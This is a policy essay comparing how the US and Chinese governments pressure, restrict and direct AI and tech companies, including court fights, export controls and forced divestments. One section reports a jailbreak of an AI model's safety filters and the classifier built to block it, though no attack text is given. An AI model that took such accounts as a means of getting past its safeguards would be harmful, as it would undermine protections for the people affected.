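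Beijing uses its purchasing power more deliberately on chips. An official list of approved processors for government computers, published in December 2023, left out Intel and AMD. In 2025 officials reportedly told data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was at an early stage. Since January 2026 Chinese products have had a 20 percent price advantage when government bodies compare bids. A developer that wants state customers therefore has to make its models run well on Chinese chips, even if it would prefer foreign ones. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over one clause in one contract, whereas these rules change what the whole industry builds without a dispute with any company.

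No leading Chinese AI developer is known to have openly refused a Chinese state buyer's terms. The nearest examples come from Unitree, a Hangzhou company that makes robot dogs. In 2022 it signed a pledge with Boston Dynamics and other manufacturers not to arm its robots, and in 2024 it denied selling to the Chinese military after its machines appeared in an army exercise. But Unitree was reassuring foreign customers, and there is no sign that the army had demanded anything.

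Chinese companies may be silent because they have no objection to the work, or because they give way in private. A company with doubts can also decide not to bid, which leaves no trace. American sanctions give them another reason to keep quiet. Washington restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025, saying it was helping China's military, and no other developer wants to advertise such a connection. The silence is weak evidence of how often Chinese companies refuse, but better evidence that none of them expects to gain from refusing publicly. Anthropic did refuse publicly, but it had courts to turn to and customers who might admire the refusal.

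## Informal pressure and its legal limits

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened for three days to exclude Anthropic from Pentagon work before doing so. Officials can apply this kind of informal pressure with very little effort and few records, even on subjects where they have no power to give orders.

Companies yield to informal pressure because the same government decides other things they need. An AI developer may be waiting for an export licence, a permit for a data centre, approval of a merger or the end of an investigation, and an official who wants a concession need not mention any of these. Suppose a merger is worth $500 million to a company's shareholders, and its managers think that annoying the president raises the chance of losing it by 10 percentage points. The expected cost is $50 million, so a $20 million concession looks worthwhile to them even if they are sure they would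 win in court.

In July 2025 the media company Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit President Trump had brought over the editing of a television interview. Many lawyers thought the suit was weak. Paramount was waiting for federal approval of its $8 billion merger with Skydance, and regulators gave it about three weeks later. The company said the two matters were unrelated, and outsiders cannot prove that they were connected.

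Officials sometimes publicize the pressure they put on companies. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and that Apple had done so. No court had ordered the removal. A few months earlier, Missouri's attorney general had written to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal documents and raised the possibility of consumer fraud. A company that receives such a letter may change its chatbot to avoid further demands.

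The government sometimes makes requests without any visible threat. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release, though no law required it. Several already did such testing, so the promise is weak evidence of government control.

### The American test for coercion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from suppressing speech, and since 1963 the Supreme Court has applied it to threats as well as orders. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, decided that year, concerned a commission that Rhode Island had created to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of "objectionable" titles, thanked them for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited distributors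 to ask what they had done about the listed books. A wholesaler stopped selling them, and the Court held that the scheme was censorship in practice.

The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) extended this to regulators who apply pressure through other companies. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that supervises insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated legal violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices held that this, if true, was unconstitutional. Vullo was free to criticise the NRA and punish real violations, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish the NRA for its views.

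Four weeks later, *Murthy v. Missouri* made such cases harder to bring. Two states and five social media users had sued, arguing that federal officials pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had gone too far. The platforms had their own rules and had begun removing such posts before much of the pressure started, so the users could not show that a particular official had caused a particular platform to remove their posts, or was likely to do so again.

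A court that follows these three cases has four things to settle:

1. Whether the person suing has standing, the right to bring the case. This requires an injury that traces back to the official, and an order against future pressure also requires evidence that more is coming.
2. Whether the official was persuading or threatening. Officials may try to "convince", as the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) puts it, but may not "coerce".
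3. Whether a reasonable listener would have understood a threat in context. Judges consider the official's power over the listener, the wording and tone, any mention of consequences, and how the listener reacted.
4. Whether the official's aim was to punish or suppress speech.

The fourth point excludes many kinds of pressure. An official who presses Apple to make its chips at Intel, or Nvidia to hand over part of its revenue, is not obviously suppressing anyone's speech. To challenge that pressure, the company would have to argue that the official had exceeded their statutory authority or skipped a required procedure. The law on coercion therefore protects a chatbot's political answers better than it protects a developer's choice of supplier.

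### Two courts on the same motive

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, applying the closely related rule against retaliation. The company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of "ordinary firmness" from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

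Government lawyers replied that the dispute was over a contract term and involved no speech. Lin rejected this, citing *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court refused to exempt pressure on business relationships from the First Amendment. There was clear evidence of a discouraging effect. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in fear or confusion, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military.

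Much of this followed from two social media posts, one by Trump and one by Hegseth. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, Calvert (2026) criticises officials who use posts to attack companies over flimsy security claims. Lin thought announcing the punishment online before the formal process had begun made little sense except as a way to make an example of Anthropic.

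A month later the D.C. Circuit applied a similar test. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the passage in which the judges accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but not that the advocacy had caused the exclusion.

Both courts considered what had changed between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The appeals judges observed that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The new development in February was the company's final refusal of a contract term. Lin observed that the two disputed restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work. Nobody had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the argument became public.

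The timing does not show whether the government was retaliating for Anthropic's criticism or responding to its refusal of the term, because Anthropic announced the refusal and made the criticism in the same public statement. The scope of the measures is better evidence. A dispute over military uses might explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but it does not explain why Hegseth told contractors to end even their private dealings with Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation therefore seems right for that order. The two designations are harder to judge, because Hegseth issued both on 3 March in nearly identical documents, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about them.

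Even Lin's ruling offers limited protection. As the digital-rights group EFF pointed out in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the judge left open whether a company's limits on how customers use its product are themselves protected speech. A developer that refuses a government request and explains why in public therefore has a stronger claim than one that refuses quietly. Lin also relied heavily on the officials' own words, including a Pentagon memorandum complaining of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and would have had much less evidence if the officials had been more discreet.

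### The FTC investigation

Officials can also press a company through legal procedures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

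The FTC ordinarily handles such matters, because a company that advertises a safe model while hiding its failures may be deceiving customers. But an investigation burdens a company long before anyone finds a breach. Executives have to prepare testimony, lawyers review thousands of documents, and investors want to know how it will end. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

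The FTC's investigation of Anthropic looks more like ordinary regulation than retaliation, because the FTC also sent a subpoena to OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms. There are still reasons to suspect a political motive. Trump had threatened Anthropic in February with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help agencies stop using its products, and he had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Anthropic therefore has reason to consider how the FTC might react when it next criticises the administration.

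A company can resist an FTC demand for documents because the agency has to go to court to enforce it. In August 2025, a judge blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, because it was probably retaliation. A company would need evidence of a bad motive to block a demand on the same ground.

### What the law misses

Courts cannot rule on pressure that nobody reports. If a developer changes its chatbot's answers after a call from an official, the company has no reason to sue, and users do not know that the answers changed. *Murthy* makes suing harder even for users who find out, because they must separate the official's influence from the company's own preferences.

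The FTC usually settles a consumer protection case through a consent order, in which the company accepts new duties, often for twenty years, without admitting that it broke the law. An AI developer could agree in this way to safety requirements that Congress has never passed, and no judge would decide whether the agency had the power to impose them.

Litigation can also outlast the dispute. The NRA sued Vullo in 2018 and won unanimously in the Supreme Court in 2024. In 2025 an appeals court still dismissed the claim against her, because officials are immune from damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. Anthropic got relief much faster, winning a temporary order against the measures on 26 March, less than a month after the two posts. By then many federal agencies had already begun removing Claude, and State Department staff had received instructions "to cancel everything with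 Anthropic ASAP".

A court order cannot bring customers back either. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) points out that Lin's final order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. It also describes requests for contractors to certify their compliance with supply-chain rules, in wording that varied between contracting offices. This gives contractors another reason to drop Claude.

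Judges are most reluctant to intervene when officials cite national security. Just Security, a law and policy journal, contrasts two Supreme Court decisions. In 2018 the Court upheld Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, despite his hostile remarks about Muslims. In 2019 it blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official reason was contrived. Neither decision established how closely judges should examine a security claim that appears to be a pretext for punishing a company. Lin compared the Pentagon's claims with its behaviour, such as its continued negotiations with a company it called a threat. The D.C. Circuit majority said that a Secretary's angry rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an action is lawful. Until the Supreme Court decides such a case, a company cannot predict which approach its judges will take.

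### Interviews and unwritten guidance in China

Chinese regulators rely on informal pressure more openly. Their usual method is the regulatory interview, or *yuetan*, in which officials summon a company's executives, tell them what is wrong and set a deadline for fixing it. The Cybersecurity Law allows provincial authorities to summon the head of an internet company when they find a serious security risk. An interview is not a penalty, and officials do not have to show that the company broke the law. But the agency that holds the interview can usually also fine the company or suspend its app.

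In April 2021, three days after fining Alibaba, Chinese regulators summoned 34 internet companies, including Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, and gave them one month to find and correct their own violations. Within days the companies published written promises to comply, without regulators having to prove a case against any of them.

Officials give other guidance by telephone or in private meetings and may never write it down. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and officials have also advised companies against buying Nvidia chips. Officials can easily deny or withdraw unwritten guidance, but a company may misjudge how firmly they mean it. Before the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York in June 2021, the internet regulator reportedly suggested that it wait and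 check its data security. Didi took this as advice and went ahead. Two days after trading began, the regulator opened a security review and stopped Didi from signing up new users.

### The campaign of 2020–22 and its costs

The Didi case was part of a wider campaign against technology companies, which began when regulators summoned Jack Ma and two Ant executives on 2 November 2020. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, raising more than $34 billion.

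| Company | What officials did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Halted its share sale in November 2020 | Ma gave up control in January 2023; regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan that July |
| Alibaba | Fined it 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021, 4 percent of its 2019 domestic sales | Alibaba accepted the fine and thanked the regulator |
| Didi | Removed its app from stores in July 2021; fined it 8 billion yuan a year later | Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022 and took new users again from January 2023 |
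| Meituan | Fined it 3.4 billion yuan in October 2021 | Meituan accepted the fine and agreed to refund deposits to merchants |

Some of these measures were reasonable competition policy. Alibaba and Meituan had made merchants promise not to sell on rival platforms, a practice that American or European regulators might also have punished. The merchants and some smaller rivals gained from the change.

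Alibaba's American shares fell by about 80 percent between October 2020 and October 2022, and Chinese technology companies as a group lost more than $1 trillion in value. Slower growth, pandemic lockdowns and rising American interest rates explain part of this. The effect of official attitudes is clearer from 16 March 2022, when Vice-Premier Liu He promised policies "favourable" to markets and a quick end to the regulatory campaign. An index of technology shares in Hong Kong rose 22 percent that day, although no law had changed. Liu also addressed the property slump and a dispute over American listings, so the whole rise cannot be credited to the regulators' change of tone, but a rise that large suggests that fear of officials had lowered prices a great deal.

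The effect on new companies is less clear. The Financial Times reported in 2024, using figures from the data company IT Juzi, that founders started about 51,000 companies in China in 2018 and only about 1,200 in 2023. IT Juzi tends to add young companies late, often after they raise money, so it undercounts recent years. The peak also came two years before the campaign, so the campaign cannot explain the whole decline.

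### Why Chinese regulation swings

The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang explains these reversals in *High Wire* (2024). She describes a hierarchy in which China's top leaders set broad goals, regulators interpret them, and companies try to guess what both will tolerate. While the leaders want growth, an agency gains little by punishing a successful company, so regulators hold back. Companies then expand into unregulated areas, and problems such as risky lending build up.

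Eventually something alarms the leaders and they signal displeasure. Every agency then has a reason to act at once, because enforcement shows loyalty and wins it authority over a rival agency. Few institutions can slow the agencies down, since courts rarely overrule regulators on such matters and the press cannot freely criticise them. The agencies go too far, and the leaders learn of the economic damage late because few people want to report it. The leaders then reverse course, and regulators go back to being lenient.

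This account fits the campaign well. By early 2023 regulators were rolling back the restrictions, as Global Finance reported in *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. The account is less useful for prediction. It implies that leniency towards AI developers could end abruptly, but nobody can say in advance which event will alarm the leaders. It also doesn't show whether they learned from the last campaign. China's filing rules for chatbots, which gave AI companies written requirements early on, suggest that officials wanted to avoid neglecting the industry and then punishing it again.

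### The turn towards private business

In February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Jack Ma, whose presence signalled that officials had forgiven him. The Private Economy Promotion Law, which followed in May, promises private companies equal treatment and forbids officials to seize property or detain owners unlawfully. It also addresses a common complaint that local police travel to other provinces to seize the assets of rich companies.

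Under China's Administrative Litigation Law, a company can challenge a fine, a seizure or the refusal of a licence in court. But a 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court excludes "administrative guidance" that has no compulsory force. Informal pressure takes the form of advice, so a company that follows an official's suggestion and loses money usually has nothing it can challenge. American courts, by contrast, will consider whether a suggestion was really a threat.

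None of the four companies fined in the campaign challenged its fine in court. Chinese companies do sue when they expect a fair hearing. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi sued the US Defense Department for listing it as linked to China's military. Xiaomi won a temporary order and within months persuaded the department to take it off the list. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit recognised that Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, had a legally protected interest at stake when the Pentagon gave it a similar label.

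### Whether legal limits weaken a government

Legal limits mostly do weaken American officials' threats, as Hegseth's failure to change Anthropic's position suggests. But they do so mainly against companies that can afford to litigate and are willing to be seen as opponents. Apple could afford to litigate but still removed the ICEBlock app.

A ruler's promises are more valuable when someone can stop the ruler from breaking them, as North and Weingast argued about English kings. China's leaders cannot easily assure private companies that they will keep their promises, because the authorities that protect those companies under the 2025 law are the ones that punished them four years earlier. Private investment in China fell in 2025 despite the meeting and the new law, though the property slump accounts for much of the decline. AI is a partial exception, as DeepSeek's huge financing round shows.

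Anthropic's relations with Washington after it sued the Pentagon suggest that legal limits can also preserve cooperation. In April 2026, with the lawsuit still under way, Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model. Senior White House officials discussed working with the company, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model. Anthropic could sue one part of the government and still work with others partly because a court had stopped the dispute from ending all its federal business. It also had commercial reasons to cooperate, and the government's size as a customer may have mattered more than the lawsuit.

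On balance, legal limits take away some of a government's power to punish its critics, but they earn it some trust when it asks companies for help over several years. The United States gains less trust than it could, because judges usually act after the damage is done and only for companies that sue. Trust matters most when officials want information. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily open their models to the government's testing centre, and they now face FTC demands for documents about safety incidents. A developer will report its worst test results to one agency only if it trusts that another will not use them against it for political reasons.

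## How fast each government can stop a company

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within five hours, the company had switched both off for everyone. Six weeks earlier, China had ordered the American company Meta to give up Manus, an AI start-up it had bought in December. Both governments got what they ordered, and the dates of the main steps are known.

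### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners to find and fix holes in software. Fable 5 was open to the public and had filters against its use for hacking. CEPA points out that the American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given officials the release date several times and heard no objection.

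The timeline combines the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) with two accounts reconstructed from interviews, Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Times are in US Eastern Time.

- 9 June: Anthropic released both models.
- 11 June: Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, meaning a way around Fable's safeguards.
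- 12 June, morning: Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model.
- 12 June, 1 pm: Officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.
- 12 June, 5:21 pm: Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreigner could use either model.
- 12 June, about 10 pm: Users lost access.
- 26 June: Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the controls on Mythos 5.
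- 30 June: The department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Lutnick's letter did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it had to cut off everyone to comply. Its older models kept running.

Anthropic could comply this quickly because both models ran on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. The Pentagon had given its own offices 180 days to replace Claude inside military systems.

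### How one letter could do this

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, normally publishes lists of goods and technologies that need an export licence. It can act faster by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export, without public comment. BIS has often used these letters to stop chip sales to China, including sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. The letters often precede general rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

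American export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. If a company in California gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats the code as exported to India. Lutnick applied the same idea to Fable and Mythos, so Anthropic needed a licence even for its own foreign employees.

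The main legal doubt is whether someone who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

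The department's best reply is probably that foreign users could copy a model through distillation. But export rules exempt finished programs from the deemed-export rule even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from a program to its source code, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The legal analogy is good, but distillation may be a greater danger in practice than reverse engineering, and Anthropic has often complained of it.

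The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested a narrower theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build attack software. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, whose text made the order harder to defend. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but required a licence for foreigners of every nationality. It also controlled whole models, while Rozenshtein's theory would cover only some of their answers.

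The department sent the letter quickly partly because it skipped some steps. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, S&P Global reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments would normally review a licence application. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans had already asked Lutnick whether he had followed the review and notice procedure that Congress set for emerging technologies.

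It would have been difficult for a court to intervene, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the statute under which people usually sue federal agencies. A challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, 18 days after imposing them. By comparison, Anthropic had waited 27 days after Trump's and Hegseth's February posts for its first court order against the Pentagon. Judges can act faster in an emergency, but a short stoppage can easily end before a court rules on whether it was legal.

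### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Another source who knew the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness".

The jailbreak may have been only the last of several worries. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* described fears that China could get access to Mythos and copy it. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it promptly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Washington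 Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic described the jailbreak in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

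Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own assessment and pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. But according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's findings give the order little support.

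Still, officials could not have known on 12 June what else the technique could do. A trick that finds harmless flaws in one program may find dangerous ones in another, and Anthropic had said Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought the company had supplied the government's argument. A pause of a few days while experts checked would have been reasonable.

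### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Lutnick's letter ending the controls listed Anthropic's promises, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic's public commitments were more detailed. It offered officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

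Anthropic had let the government test its models for nearly two years, so it might have promised some of this anyway. But it would not have taken down Fable, which officials had asked it to do that morning without success. That makes the shutdown one of the clearest examples of government control over an AI developer. In September Lutnick told Axios that the company had "done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

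The letter also gave the government more leverage over other developers. An executive order of 2 June had invited companies to share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly avoided a licensing system. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI never received a letter like Lutnick's, but it had seen the effect of one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route.

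### The order to undo the Manus deal

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025 the company moved its legal base to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Many Chinese start-ups have made similar moves, often to reach American investors and customers, a practice known as "Singapore-washing".

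- 29 December 2025: Meta acquired Manus for about $2 billion.
- 8 January 2026: China's commerce ministry said that it and other departments would examine the deal.
- March: The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned the co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing, questioned them and told them that they could not leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) carried the news on 25 March.
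- 27 April: The NDRC prohibited the investment and told the parties to undo it.
- Early June: Meta cut Manus employees off from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).
- 11 August: Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some users' data from the months under Meta.
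- 12 August: Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought the company back.
- 3 September: TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirmed that the original founders were running it independently.

The Chinese government ordered Meta to unwind its Manus deal almost 16 weeks after its first public statement on the deal, and the companies took another 15 weeks to announce their separation. Meta said in April that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026), but it carried out the order.

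The NDRC's published order against a buyer in California and a company in Singapore was a single sentence with no detailed reasons. Its practical leverage came partly from the two founders, who were in China and could not leave. Meta also had a reason to avoid a fight, because Chinese advertisers brought in about $18 billion of its revenue in 2024, although Facebook and Instagram are blocked in China. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each factor mattered.

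Chinese courts could not review the order, because the Foreign Investment Law makes security-review decisions final and courts do not hear challenges to decisions that a statute makes final. But the order could not restore the position before the sale. Meta had already integrated Manus into its business, as O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes, and its engineers would still know what they had seen in those five months.

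Beijing may have cared more about deterring other founders from selling their companies abroad. The order fits the regulators' wider pressure on start-ups to drop their foreign parent companies. A founder can move a company to Singapore in a few months but is still within Beijing's reach when visiting China.

### Limits on travel

Travel bans work faster than investment reviews because the government can impose them without a company's cooperation. Chinese law lets central government departments stop a citizen from leaving if the departure might harm national security. Xiao and Ji lived in Singapore, but after they went to a meeting in Beijing, they were not allowed to leave China.

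The limits on other AI staff are looser and harder to document, but they may go further than the unwritten advice against visiting the United States. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's parent, High-Flyer, was holding their passports. It is not clear whether officials ordered this or High-Flyer chose it as a precaution, since a company that expects officials to worry about its engineers may well act before being asked.

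The American government normally cannot stop an engineer who has broken no law from leaving the country, but it can restrict who works on what. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American citizens and permanent residents from helping China make advanced chips unless they had a licence, and American employees of Chinese chip companies stopped work within days. In June 2026 a restriction barred foreigners inside an American company from using a model that some of them had helped to build.

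### Comparing the cases

The nearest American match for the Manus order came in 2019, when the committee that screens foreign investment pushed Kunlun Tech, a Chinese gaming company, to give up Grindr, an American dating app it already owned. Kunlun agreed that May to sell Grindr by June 2020, and met the deadline.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (US) | Manus (China) | Grindr (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | "Is informed" letter | Investment review, backed by travel bans on two founders | Investment review |
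| Time to compliance | Under 5 hours | 15 weeks | 13 months |
| Breadth | All users worldwide | One company and its buyer | One company and its owner |
| Reversal | Lifted after 18 days; can return | None | None |
| Could a court intervene? | Yes, on narrow grounds | No | Only over unfair procedure |

Washington appears hundreds of times faster than Beijing when Fable is compared with Manus, mostly because switching off a service takes less time than taking apart a merger. Grindr is more like Manus, and Beijing moved faster on Manus than Washington did on Grindr. But American officials gave Kunlun more than a year to sell Grindr, which left it time to find a buyer at a good price. Manus already had willing buyers among its former shareholders. By June its early Chinese backers were planning to pay the full $2 billion, according to Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm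 from Meta*.

China also stopped Ant's share sale and Didi's app almost overnight. Both governments can evidently halt a public launch or service in a day or two when they are determined to, so a difference of a few hours between them means little.

These cases are too few to rank the two systems, even if the tasks had been identical. They are also only the cases that became public. When a developer postpones a model after a phone call, there is no formal order whose speed can be measured. Speed also doesn't show how often a government tries to stop a company and fails. A useful comparison would need a list of every attempt, including those that companies talked officials out of, and neither government has made one public.

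### What speed cost in June

Lutnick's letter restricted people who had nothing to do with the danger. Under its terms, a British bank trying to protect its network needed a licence, but an American criminal did not. The rule also covered foreign engineers at Anthropic who could have helped to repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein warned of the same problem with any control on the models' weights. The rule did not cover other models that could do everything in the Amazon report, including Kimi, a Chinese model. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Officials answered that no rival had reached the level of Mythos. That justified worrying about Mythos but was a poor reason to treat this jailbreak as an emergency.

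Much of this followed from the law officials used. No federal statute gives them a general power to halt an AI model that looks unsafe. Export law was available and quick, but it restricts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is likely to misuse a model. The NDRC's order was narrower, since Manus's users could mostly keep using the product, although some lost their data. It was also easier to target, because it dealt with one company's owner rather than a model's millions of users.

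The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that in the United States, CAISI knows how to test models but cannot restrict them, and BIS, which can, does not specialise in testing. The think tank would let BIS act only on a written finding from CAISI, though it admits that this might discourage developers from sharing test results. War on the Rocks published a proposal for a narrow emergency power with written reasons, strict time limits and court review. Such a power would probably have taken longer than one afternoon to use, but if it had let officials pause Fable for everyone while CAISI checked the Amazon report, they would not have needed to pretend that foreigners were the problem.

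## How fast each government can get companies to build what it wants

Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department's order within hours in June 2026 because it only had to switch off two models. Building something takes materials, skilled people, money and time, which an order does not supply.

How much a government can speed companies up depends on what it wants from them. It may want more of something they already make, such as masks or artillery shells. It may want something that officials can describe but no company in the country has made, such as a Chinese AI chip as good as Nvidia's. Or it may want a discovery, which officials cannot specify because nobody yet knows what will work. China is ahead at making more of existing goods, mainly because it has more factories. The record on goals that officials can describe is mixed, and neither government can reliably order a discovery.

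### The legal powers

Washington's main law for this purpose is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a 2025 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes three working parts:

- Title I lets agencies put a priority rating on a contract, so that the company must fill it before its other orders. It also lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities.
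- Title III lets agencies pay companies to expand production, through purchases, promises to purchase, subsidies and loans.
- Title VII lets agencies demand information about an industry, and sign voluntary agreements under which competitors can cooperate with some protection from antitrust law.

Agencies use some of these powers far more than others. They placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings from fiscal year 2018 through 2024, almost all for military goods, because the Pentagon rates every procurement contract it signs. Over the same period, they carried out one allocation order and invested $3.2 billion under Title III, less than $500 million a year. Title III normally requires a finding by the president, and Pentagon officials told GAO that getting one takes six to twelve months, although presidents can waive this step in an emergency.

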